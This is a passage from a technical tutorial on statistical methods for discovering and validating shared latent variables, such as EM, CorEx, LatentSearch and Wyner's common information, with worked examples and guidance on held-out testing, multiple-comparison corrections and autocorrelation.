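Any two measurements of θ have a covariance of 1, so all three products are 1. If measurements 1 and 2 came from a faulty instrument that added 0.1 to their covariance, the first product would be 1.1. Silva and Scheines use such constraints to work out which observables share a hidden cause. The constraints miss any dependence that doesn't affect covariances.

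Latent class models are the discrete counterpart. Λ has k possible values, and the observables are independent given Λ. The standard way to fit one is expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps:

1. From the current rule P(λ|x), compute P(λ) and each P(λ|xj) by averaging over the rows.
2. Replace the rule with

P(λ|x) ∝ P(λ) × [P(λ|x1)/P(λ)] × ... × [P(λ|xn)/P(λ)]

EM, which is usually used to maximize the likelihood of the data, also minimizes the mediation error. The mediation error of a rule is the smallest KL divergence from the joint distribution of X and Λ to any latent class model. Step 1 finds the closest model for the current rule, and step 2 finds the best rule for that model, so neither step can raise the error. When the steps no longer change anything, the mediation error equals the divergence between the data and the fitted model.

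Each round takes one pass through the data. The limit on k is essential because, as Silva and Scheines note, any data fit some latent variable model if nothing restricts the model. With enough values, Λ could be a copy of X.

### Updating a small table by hand

Suppose the only observables are the bits B and C. The pair (B, C) is (0, 0) or (1, 1) with probability 0.475 each, and (0, 1) or (1, 0) with probability 0.025 each. Λ has two values, and its initial distribution depends only weakly on the bits. It is 1 with probability 0.6 if both bits are 1, 0.4 if both are 0, and 0.5 if they differ.

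Step 1 gives P(Λ=1) = 0.5 and P(Λ=1|B=1) = 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.595, and likewise for C. In step 2, if both bits are 1, Λ = 1 gets a weight of 0.595²/0.5 = 0.708 and Λ = 0 gets 0.405²/0.5 = 0.328. The new probability of Λ = 1 is therefore 0.708/(0.708 + 0.328) = 0.683. If the bits differ, the two weights are equal and the probability stays at 0.5.

In the second round, P(Λ=1|B=1) is 0.95 × 0.683 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.674. The weights are 0.909 and 0.212, and the probability rises to 0.811. Further rounds continue in the same direction:

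| Updates | P(Λ=1) when both bits are 1 | Mediation error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.689 |
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.629 |
| 2 | 0.811 | 0.462 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.177 |
| 4 | 0.992 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.0002 |

The rule can converge to W, but the outcome depends on the starting point. If every probability starts at 0.5, the updates change nothing and Λ remains pure noise. If Λ starts as B, it stays there because B already mediates exactly.

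### Correlation Explanation

Ver Steeg and Galstyan's algorithm, Correlation Explanation (CorEx), searches for several factors at once. It divides the observables into groups that don't overlap, with one factor for each group, and maximizes the total dependence that the factors explain within their groups. The steps are:

1. Start with a random rule for each factor, and a random weight between 0.5 and 1 for each pair of a factor and an observable.
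2. Estimate P(λ) and each P(λ|xj) for every factor from the rows.
3. Update each factor's rule with the same product as in EM, but raise each ratio P(λ|xj)/P(λ) to the power of the corresponding weight.
4. Shift each observable's weights towards the factor with which it shares the most information.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the result is stable.

With a single factor and all weights equal to 1, this is the EM update. The analyst can then treat the factors as new observables and run the algorithm again, which builds a tree of increasingly general factors.

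The time per round grows linearly with the number of observables. Ver Steeg and Galstyan cite other methods for learning trees of latent variables whose time grows with the second to fifth power of that number. For fixed weights, no update lowers the objective, but the algorithm may stop at a local optimum.

CorEx sorted the 50 statements in a personality survey, using answers from about 10,000 people, into five groups that exactly matched the five traits the survey was designed to measure. None of the other methods Ver Steeg and Galstyan tried did this, even when given the number of groups. On DNA data from 952 people, one CorEx factor perfectly identified those from Oceania, and others almost perfectly identified Native Americans, sub-Saharan Africans and gender.

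On posts from 20 internet discussion groups, some factors perfectly identified the posts of three frequent authors. These authors ended their posts with long quotations that the data cleaning had failed to remove. The words of a quotation always appear together, so a factor that records whether the quotation is present explains a lot of dependence. A factor can therefore score highly because it captures a strongly shared pattern, even if that pattern is not interesting.

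Later work extended the method to continuous data. According to *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation* (2017), a linear version estimated the covariances of stock returns from small samples better than leading methods such as GLASSO. Another application to monthly returns of S&P 500 companies found factors that corresponded to industries.

These evaluations compared the factors with known labels or measured their usefulness for another task, so they don't show whether the factors are natural latents. CorEx can succeed even when strong redundancy fails badly. In Ver Steeg and Galstyan's simulations, each observable in a group of size c reveals the group's hidden bit with probability 2/c and is otherwise blank. With ten observables per group, any single observable leaves 0.8 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit. Nine together leave about 0.13 bits, so the factor does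 much better on weak redundancy.

The analyst can also overestimate the explained dependence by computing it from the rows used in the search. Suppose there are 20,000 rows and 10,000 two-valued observables. By the earlier chi-squared argument, a two-valued label assigned at random would appear to share about 0.36 bits with them in total. A label chosen to maximize the score would appear to share more. Measuring predictor losses on fresh rows avoids this problem.

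### LatentSearch

If some latent is nearly a function of every mediator, a search for the mediator with the lowest entropy will find it or something close to it. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund* gives a short proof. Let Y be a latent with H(Y|M) ≤ ε for every mediator M, and suppose that Y itself mediates. Let Z be the mediator with the lowest entropy. Then H(Z) ≤ H(Y), so

H(Z|Y) = H(Z) − H(Y) + H(Y|Z) ≤ ε

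Z is then determined to within 2ε by every mediator.

Kocaoglu, Shakkottai and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Latent Variable Discovery*, introduced an algorithm for this kind of search, LatentSearch. It works on two discrete observables and minimizes

I(X1;X2|Λ) + β H(Λ)

where β sets the price of entropy. The update is

P(λ|x1,x2) ∝ P(λ|x1) P(λ|x2) / P(λ)^(1−β)

With β = 0, this is the EM update for two observables. A larger β favours values of Λ that are already common, so rare values tend to disappear. Kocaoglu and colleagues prove that every fixed point of the updates is a stationary point of the objective, and that with β = 1 the updates converge to a local minimum or a saddle point.

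In the example of B and C, the search can miss a better latent. With the earlier starting rule, the two values of Λ remain equally common, so β cancels out of the update and the search always ends at W. When β = 1, W has a loss of 1 bit, while a constant latent has a loss of only 0.714 bits. In their simulations, Kocaoglu and colleagues therefore ran 1,000 updates from each of 40 random starting rules and kept the lowest-entropy latent whose mediation error was at most 0.001. Gradient descent on the same objective took about 350,000 steps to converge and found worse solutions.

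They wanted to tell whether two variables affect each other directly or only share a hidden cause. They prove that if the variables do affect each other, and the probabilities are drawn at random, then no latent with fewer values than either observable mediates exactly. An exact mediator with few values is therefore unlikely to exist by accident. They also tested the method on eight variables from a US census dataset with 45,222 people. The resulting graph of direct links differed from a standard method's graph by only one link. However, the result depended heavily on the entropy threshold, and a higher threshold removed every link.

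*Applications of Common Entropy for Causal Inference* (2020), the published version, uses the information-theory term "common entropy" for the lowest entropy an exact mediator can have.

LatentSearch doesn't measure redundancy, but for two observables the analyst can calculate it from the output:

H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ) + H(Λ|X) − I(X1;X2)

If Λ is deterministic, H(Λ|X) is zero, and adding the mediation error to both sides gives a total error of 2 × [I(X1;X2|Λ) + ½ H(Λ)] − I(X1;X2). So among deterministic latents, minimizing the LatentSearch objective with β = ½ is the same as minimizing the total error. For B, the objective is 0.5 and the total error is 2 × 0.5 − 0.714 = 0.286 bits, as before. In the census test, Kocaoglu and colleagues used β no higher than 0.025, which puts almost all the weight on mediation.

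The algorithm needs the whole table of P(x1,x2), so it is practical only when both observables have few values. With ten private noise bits, the table has 4.2 million cells, and a rule with two values needs a probability for each value in every cell.

### Wyner's common information

The Wyner common information is the smallest I(X;Λ) that a latent Λ can have if it exactly mediates between two observables X1 and X2. The identity from *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* implies that an exact mediator's two stochastic redundancy errors add up to I(X;Λ) − I(X1;X2). A solution to Wyner's problem therefore also has the lowest sum of these errors among exact mediators.

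The problem is hard in general. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute*, prove that no algorithm can compute either quantity exactly in polynomial time unless P = NP. An exact mediator splits the table of P(x1,x2) into pieces, one for each value of Λ. The observables are independent within each piece, so the piece's nonzero cells must form a rectangle. Finding the best mediator can therefore require finding a large rectangle of nonzero cells, which is NP-hard. Replacing the zeros in the table with tiny probabilities doesn't make finding the best mediator easier.

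Approximating to very high accuracy is also hard. Bruno and Vaccaro rule out fast algorithms that guarantee errors below 1/(8N²) bits for Wyner's common information or 1/(2N) bits for common entropy, where N is the number of nonzero cells. With 1,000 nonzero cells, the limit for common entropy is 0.0005 bits. Their theorem leaves open whether a fast algorithm could always get within 0.01 bits, which would be enough for most candidates.

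Even the small table of B and C has several exact mediators. One of them splits the table's probability into two pieces. The first contains three of the four cells and 0.3% of the probability in the fourth, where both bits are 1. The second contains the rest of the fourth cell.

| Exact mediator | H(Λ) | I(X;Λ) | Sum of stochastic redundancy errors | Sum of deterministic redundancy errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
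| B or C | 1 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| W | 1 | 0.942 | 0.229 | 0.344 |
| The two pieces above | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.271 | 0.297 |

W has the lowest stochastic errors, the two pieces have the lowest entropy, and B and C have the lowest deterministic errors. All have a mediation error of zero, so an algorithm that uses only mediation error can't distinguish between them.

Allowing some leftover dependence makes more sense with real data. *Incomplete Multiview Learning via Wyner Common Information* (2025) minimizes I(X;Λ) subject to a limit on I(XS; the rest | Λ) for each split of the observables into a group XS and the rest. The method expresses the objective as the difference of two convex functions, a standard technique for nonconvex problems. The paper applies it to clustering items that have several kinds of measurements, some of which may be missing.

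The problem is much easier for normal data, because the canonical correlations determine Wyner's common information exactly (Karakasis and Saad, 2026, *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*). Canonical correlation analysis finds the linear combination of X1 and the linear combination of X2 that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on. It needs only covariance matrices and a standard matrix decomposition, so local optima are not a problem. For a single pair with correlation ρ, the common information is ½ log2((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). The two groups of 12 measurements have a correlation of 0.980, which gives 3.30 bits. This is exactly the information that all 24 measurements contain about θ, so θ is a solution to Wyner's problem.

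### Neural versions

A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. An encoder draws Λ from a distribution that depends on the data, and a decoder predicts the data from Λ. If the decoder predicts each observable separately, then in nats

explained dependence ≥ H(X1) + ... + H(Xn) + average of [ log Q(x1|λ) + ... + log Q(xn|λ) ] − average of D( P(Λ|x) ‖ R(Λ) )

where Q is the decoder's prediction and R is a fixed distribution over Λ, called the prior. The entropies don't depend on Λ, and the rest is the usual training objective of a variational autoencoder. *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation* arrives at this connection from the CorEx objective.

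The observables must match the decoder's structure. If they are image patches, the decoder can model dependence within a patch but has to predict the patches independently given Λ. Ranking candidates by this bound is less reliable than ranking them by the explained dependence, since the gap between the two can differ between networks. The latent is usually continuous, so the analyst has to round it before measuring deterministic redundancy.

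Deep canonical correlation analysis instead emphasizes redundancy. It trains one network on X1 and another on X2 to make their outputs as correlated as possible. An output that both observables determine is redundant, but it may leave much of their dependence unexplained, so mediation still needs checking afterwards. Karakasis and Saad warn that flexible networks can produce agreement that doesn't reflect anything real in the data. Measuring the correlation on rows not used for training exposes agreement that comes from memorization.

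### Different factors that fit equally well

Even unlimited data and a perfect search can leave the latent variable undetermined. Peeters (2026) analyses this problem for factor models in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*. The problem dates back to Edwin Wilson, who pointed out in a review of Spearman's 1927 book that many different variables could serve as the general intelligence factor.

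The observables usually determine a factor only partly. Write the factor as the best prediction from the data plus a remainder, F = F̂ + R. The remainder is independent of the data, so F̂ − R has exactly the same relationship to the observables as F̂ + R. Both are valid factors with the same errors. If the data explain a fraction ρ² of the factor's variance, the correlation between the two is

2ρ² − 1

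With ρ² = 0.5, two people could hold completely uncorrelated factors that fit the data equally well.

A single measurement explains 80% of the variance in θ, so two valid factors could have a correlation as low as 0.6. With all 24 measurements, the minimum correlation is 0.979. Peeters shows that the indeterminacy disappears as the number of informative observables grows to infinity, and concludes that factor models suit very high-dimensional data better than they suit traditional surveys.

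Deterministic redundancy rules out this kind of ambiguity, as it did for the rainfall in Honolulu, but mediation and stochastic redundancy don't. Peeters also connects the problem to posterior collapse, in which the encoder of a variational autoencoder ignores the data and draws Λ from the prior. Λ is then all remainder and explains none of the dependence.

### Condensation

A single latent can't always describe what a set of observables share. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) allows a separate latent for each subset of the observables. In the earlier example of three boxes of doughnuts, the latent for all three boxes would be the proportion of big doughnuts, the latent for boxes 1 and 2 would be the proportion of vanilla ones, and the latents for individual boxes would contain the remaining details.

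Abram Demski's introduction to the theory, *Condensation*, compares the latents to reference notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has labels for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching label. The goal is to organize the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks.

A condensation's conditioned score for a set of observables T is a sum over the latents needed to determine those observables. Each latent contributes its entropy given the latents with broader labels. The score can't be less than H(X_T), the joint entropy of the observables in T. A condensation is perfect if its score equals this minimum for every T.

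For example, suppose that one latent Λ belongs to every observable and that each observable has a notebook for its remaining details. The score for T then exceeds the minimum by

(mediation error of Λ among the observables in T) + H(Λ|XT)

For a single observable, the excess is the redundancy error. For all the observables together, it is the mediation error if Λ is a function of the data. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) proves that a latent with mediation and redundancy errors of at most ε gives a condensation whose excess is at most 2ε for every T. In the other direction, it proves that combining all the latents that belong to more than one observable in a good condensation gives a latent with small mediation and weak redundancy errors. Strong redundancy also holds if almost all the shared information belongs to every observable.

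Condensation has its own translation theorem. Given two perfect condensations of the same observables, any latent in one, together with all the latents in that condensation that have broader labels, determines the corresponding combination in the other, and vice versa. Eisenstat also proves a version for imperfect condensations, with extra error terms.

*Elementary Condensation*, an attempt to compute the theory's basic quantities, notes that Eisenstat's paper doesn't include an algorithm. Nobody else appears to have published one that finds good condensations from data. The number of possible labels is a serious obstacle, since 10 observables have 1,023 non-empty subsets and 30 have more than a billion. CorEx is probably the closest existing method, because its trees also assign factors to groups of observables. But its groups can't partly overlap, and its objective doesn't include the conditioned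 score.

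## A complete check of a candidate latent

Any of these searches returns a candidate whose errors look small on the rows used to find it. To check whether they really are small, an analyst has to measure them again on other rows, following an order of steps that prevents changing the criteria after seeing the results.

### The order of work

1. Write down the observables and their grouping, the version of redundancy, and the tolerance.
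2. Divide the rows into three parts, for search, fitting and evaluation. Keep all the rows from one recording, document or person in the same part.
3. Search for Λ on the search rows by any method, then freeze the rule.
4. On the fitting rows, train and calibrate a predictor of Λ from each observable, and train any model that the mediation estimates need. Do the two calibration runs described below while the settings can still change.
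5. On the evaluation rows, compute H(Λ), the log loss from each observable with its upper limit, two estimates of the mediation error, and the total errors of the trivial latents. Do this once.
6. Report all of these numbers, the assumptions behind them, and how many candidates the search covered.

*Inference conditional on selection* (2026) points out that with a split, an analyst can make the choice by ad hoc exploration of the search rows. Those rows then contribute nothing to the final estimate. An analyst who tries ten random splits and reports the most convincing one has made a new selection, as *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) warns. Seeing the evaluation result, adjusting the rule and evaluating again is also a new selection.

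The two mediation estimates should have different weaknesses. Counting overstates the error when the table is sparse, but it works equally well however the observables encode their dependence. A trained classifier still works when the table is sparse, but it misses any dependence that its features can't express. For images or text, conditional InfoNCE and the conditional version of MINDE are a good pair, because the first underestimates and the second overestimates near zero. If the two estimates disagree and the calibration runs don't explain why, it is safer to use the higher one when deciding whether to accept a candidate.

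### Why the best of many looks too good

Suppose a search covers 1,000 candidates that all have a true mediation error of 0.10 bits, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest estimate is above x only if all 1,000 are, which has probability (1 − F(x))^1000, where F(x) is the chance that a single estimate falls below x. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) use the same argument in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* to calculate the expected best result of n training runs. With normal noise, the expected minimum of m estimates is

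true error − c(m) × standard deviation

where c(m) depends only on m. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the approximation

c(m) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln m) + 0.942)⁴

For m = 1,000 this is 3.24, so the lowest estimate averages 0.10 − 3.24 × 0.02 = 0.035 bits. With a tolerance of 0.05 bits, at least one candidate passes 99.8% of the time, although none should.

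Fresh rows remove the bias, because their noise did not affect the choice. If the evaluation estimate is as precise as the search estimates, it averages 0.10 bits, and the candidate passes by mistake only 0.6% of the time.

When the candidates' true errors differ, part of the winner's advantage is real. Suppose the true errors also vary around 0.10 bits with a standard deviation of 0.02. The winner's estimate then averages 0.008 bits on the search rows and 0.054 bits on fresh rows. By Bajgar and colleagues' formula, the share of the apparent improvement that remains on fresh rows is the correlation between a candidate's two estimates, which is 0.5 here.

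Near-copies among the candidates make the bias smaller. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) describes how groups of highly correlated candidates behave like a smaller number of independent ones. If the 1,000 candidates form 50 groups of near-copies, c falls from 3.24 to about 2.25. c grows slowly with the number of independent candidates. For 166 million, the formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* give about 5.8.

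An analyst with too few rows to split can widen the interval instead, most simply by dividing the 5% by the number of candidates, as for the 80 predictors earlier. For 1,000 candidates, the interval extends 4.06 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) shortens the interval by correcting mainly for candidates close enough to the winner to have plausibly won. If one candidate is far ahead of the rest, this interval approaches the ordinary one.

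### Testing millions of triples

To accept a triple from the search over recorded variables, an analyst has to reject the hypothesis that the largest of its three conditional informations is at least the tolerance. If each of the 166 million triples gets its own 5% test, as many as 8.3 million bad ones can pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false acceptance below 5%.

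Only tests on the evaluation rows count towards this number, so a search on separate rows makes the correction much cheaper:

| Triples tested on the evaluation rows | Required p-value | Standard errors below the tolerance | Rows needed, relative to one test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 3.29 | 2.8 |
| 63,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.80 | 5.1 |
| 166 million | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.19 | 8.0 |

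The last column assumes normally distributed estimates and an 80% chance of accepting a triple whose true error is zero. The eightfold increase, which may look manageable, relies on the normal approximation six standard errors from the centre, where it is rarely reliable.

Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × q/m, and accepts the first k triples. On average, at most a fraction q of the accepted triples are false. If 10,000 of the 166 million pass with q = 5%, the cut-off is 3 × 10⁻⁶, 10,000 times Bonferroni's, and on average up to about 500 of the accepted triples are false. The guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence, and tests of triples that share variables may meet neither condition. Dividing q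 by about 19.5 (the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m) makes the guarantee hold under any dependence.

Both corrections make a search keep more triples it should reject when the test has the wrong null hypothesis. Suppose the search keeps every triple for which a test fails to reject exact conditional independence. With 1,000 rows, a Bonferroni correction for 166 million tests cuts the chance of detecting a simple dependence of 0.01 bits from 96% to about 0.5%, so the search keeps almost every triple with such a dependence.

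With B shuffles, the p-value also can't fall below 1/(B + 1), so screening the 499,500 pairs for dependence with Bonferroni would take about 10 million shuffles per pair. Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues (2019) avoid needing so many in *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing*, which infers networks from brain recordings. They compare the strongest candidate with the strongest value in each shuffled dataset, so the shuffled data go through the same selection as the real data. For the pair screen, an analyst can shuffle every variable separately, record the largest mutual information among all pairs, and do this 99 times. A pair passes at the 5% level if its mutual information exceeds at least 95 of the 99 maxima. At a millisecond per pair, this takes about 14 hours.

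### Planting a latent with known errors

You can test the whole pipeline in the same way as the single estimator earlier, by adding a weak, known dependence. The test uses a planted dataset with the same number of rows and the same kind of observables as the real one.

In the shared-bit data, the analyst can replace one noise bit of X1 with a new fair bit, and one noise bit of X2 with a copy of that new bit, flipped 31.6% of the time. These two bits share 0.10 bits of information, so B now has a mediation error of 0.10 bits, and the table stays the same size. With 10,000 rows and two noise bits, estimating the error from counts and subtracting the average estimate over shuffles within each value of B gives 0.10 bits. With six noise bits, the estimate is 0.94 bits before the subtraction and 0.08 bits after it.

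A second planted dataset can carry the same 0.10 bits in a parity. The noise bits of X1 and those of X2 have the same parity (an odd or even number of ones) in 68.4% of rows. Counting gives the same results as before, because the new data differ only in how the values are labeled. A classifier that adds up evidence from matches between single bits of X1 and X2 would find the 0.10 bits in the first dataset and nothing in the second.

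With real observables, the analyst can shuffle them against each other to remove whatever they share, then insert a latent of known strength. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż and colleagues) shows how to construct many kinds of data with known mutual information. Distorting each observable with an invertible function adds variety without changing their mutual information. If the analyst repeats the run on 100 planted datasets, the 95% limits should hold in about 95 of them, and fewer than 90 suggests a problem.

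The planted error should be about as large as the tolerance, because an estimator's accuracy at one strength of dependence is a poor guide to its accuracy at another. In a test by Foresti and colleagues with 10,000 samples, the error of Kraskov and colleagues' method was 2% of the true value when the dependence was weak and 61% when it was ten times as strong. Accuracy also depends on the type of data. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) reports that with 16 independent sources of shared information, every estimator it tested was inaccurate on normally distributed data, but some remained accurate on images and text.

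Novelli and colleagues ran this kind of check on simulated networks of up to 100 nodes. With 10,000 samples, their algorithm found over 98% of the real links on average, and over 98% of the links it reported were real. With 1,000 samples or fewer, nearly all the links it reported were still real, but it missed more real links. A mediation check that missed dependence in the same way would accept bad latents.

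### Shuffling the observables against each other

The other calibration run repeats the whole procedure, including the search, on data in which X1 and X2 are independent. The analyst creates these data by shuffling the rows of X2 while leaving X1 in place. Shuffling within values of Λ would instead preserve the dependence that Λ explains.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that responded to social emotions, because nobody had corrected for the number of tests. The paper similarly shows that a simple predictor could extract the sentiment of film reviews, with better than chance accuracy, from the activations of a language model with random weights.

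A candidate latent can correctly have small errors on shuffled data, because a constant is a perfect natural latent of independent observables. A pipeline that checks only whether both errors are small will therefore be right to approve a constant. The relevant measure is the improvement over the trivial latents. On shuffled data the constant's total error is zero, so no latent can improve on it, and any apparent improvement comes from estimator error or overfitting. If the real data show a larger improvement than all 20 of 20 shuffled copies, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

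If the observables are activations of a neural network, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends repeating the analysis on the same architecture with random weights. A latent that also appears in the random-weight network may reflect the inputs or the architecture instead of anything the trained network learned.

### Rows that depend on each other

The intervals and tests so far treat the rows as independent draws, but neighbouring tokens, video frames and conversation turns are usually similar. If neighbouring rows have a correlation of ρ that fades geometrically with distance, the average over N rows is only as accurate as an average over

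N_eff = N × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent rows. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, applied this effective sample size to 66 measures of conversations between people and language models. For running totals, ρ was 0.928, so 11,639 turns were worth about 435 independent ones. Of 81 associations that passed ordinary tests, 34 failed after correction. On held-out conversations, 57% of the associations that survived the correction replicated, against 30% of those that had passed only the ordinary tests.

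For redundancy, ρ is the correlation between the log losses of neighbouring rows. With 10,000 video frames and ρ = 0.9, the effective sample size is 526, and the simplest margin for B's redundancy error grows from 0.09 to about 0.39 bits. An analyst who ignores the correlation will report an upper limit that is far too low.

For mediation, memory reduces the effective number of rows only when both observables have it. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (Cliff, Novelli and colleagues, 2020) derives corrected tests for correlations, mutual information and conditional mutual information in normal data. When the memory fades geometrically, the correction replaces ρ with the product of the two observables' row-to-row correlations, measured after subtracting what Λ predicts. If both are 0.9, the product is 0.81, and 10,000 rows give about as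 much information as 1,050 independent ones. An uncorrected 5% test would then reject a perfect mediator about half the time. On real brain scans, Cliff and colleagues found that a standard test of mutual information had a false positive rate of over 80%, and that filtering out the memory before testing did not reliably correct it.

Shuffling single rows destroys their dependence on earlier rows, so the test statistic varies too little across shuffles and the test rejects too often, as *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2017) explains. It is better to shuffle whole recordings, as Novelli and colleagues do with repeated trials. For confidence intervals, Schessl resamples whole conversations with replacement and recomputes the result each time. This suits averages such as log losses but works badly for counts in sparse tables, where repeated rows look like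 extra dependence.

An analyst with a single long recording can split it into stretches separated by gaps longer than the process's memory. For the split to be valid, the later stretch must be nearly independent of the earlier one. *Sample Splitting and Weak Assumption Inference For Time Series* (2019) studies when such splits are valid.

### The shared bit from start to finish

Suppose an analyst has 30,000 independent rows of the shared-bit data and uses 10,000 for each part. The search returns B, and the predictors learn to read the first bit of each observable, with a minimum probability of 0.01. The table gives typical results in bits:

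| Measurement | True value | 2 noise bits | 6 noise bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy of B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Redundancy error from X1 | 0 | 0.01, at most 0.02 | 0.01, at most 0.02 |
| Redundancy error from X2 | 0.286 | 0.29, at most 0.32 | 0.29, at most 0.32 |
| Dependence that B explains | 0.714 | at least 0.68 | at least 0.68 |
| Mediation error, raw counts | 0 | 0.003 | 0.86 |
| Mediation error, counts minus shuffles | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
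| Mediation error, classifier on matching bits | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Planted error, counts minus shuffles | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Planted error in a parity, classifier | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled observables, raw counts for a constant | 0 | 0.004 | 1.23 |

The redundancy rows support a claim in both cases. Their upper limits come from the Maurer-Pontil interval and hold together with 95% confidence.

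The comparison with a constant latent is also secure in both cases, even without a good estimate of B's mediation error, because that error cancels out, as it did in the earlier ranking of candidates. B is better than a constant latent because its redundancy errors add up to at most 0.34 bits, while it explains at least 0.68 bits. B is also better than a copy of either observable, unless its mediation error is close to 1 bit in the case with two noise bits, or close to 3 bits in the case with six.

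With two noise bits, the raw count supports a claim of mediation. The 0.003 bits correspond to a likelihood-ratio statistic G of about 42, which is its expected value if B mediates perfectly. If the true error were 0.0015 bits, the expected value would be about 63, and a result as low as 42 would occur less than 5% of the time. The analyst can therefore report a mediation error of at most 0.0015 bits. This bound assumes that the rows are independent, but it doesn't depend on how the dependence might be encoded.

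With six noise bits, the raw count is useless, since the shuffled run returns 1.23 bits when nothing is shared. The classifier's zero is weak evidence because it also returns zero for the planted parity. The count minus shuffles is more informative because it varies by only about 0.01 bits between samples, so the 0.08 bits it gives for a planted error of 0.10 is far from zero. The analyst can say that leftover dependence of the planted kinds is well below 0.1 bits. They can't claim an error below 0.01 bits, which would be too small to distinguish from the variation between samples, or give an upper limit that covers every kind of dependence.

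### Questions to put to a published claim

- Did the choice of observables, grouping and tolerance come before the results?
- How many candidates, groupings and settings did the search cover, including the ones that failed?
- Did any of the rows behind the reported errors help to choose Λ or train a predictor?
- What are the mediation error, every redundancy error and the entropy of the latent, in bits, and does the latent beat a constant and a copy?
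- Does the mediation estimator tend to err high or low, and does a second one with a different weakness agree?
- What did the same pipeline return for a planted error the size of the tolerance, and for shuffled observables?
- How many independent recordings, documents or people do the rows come from?
- Which assumption rules out dependence that the estimators would miss, and what supports it apart from the data?
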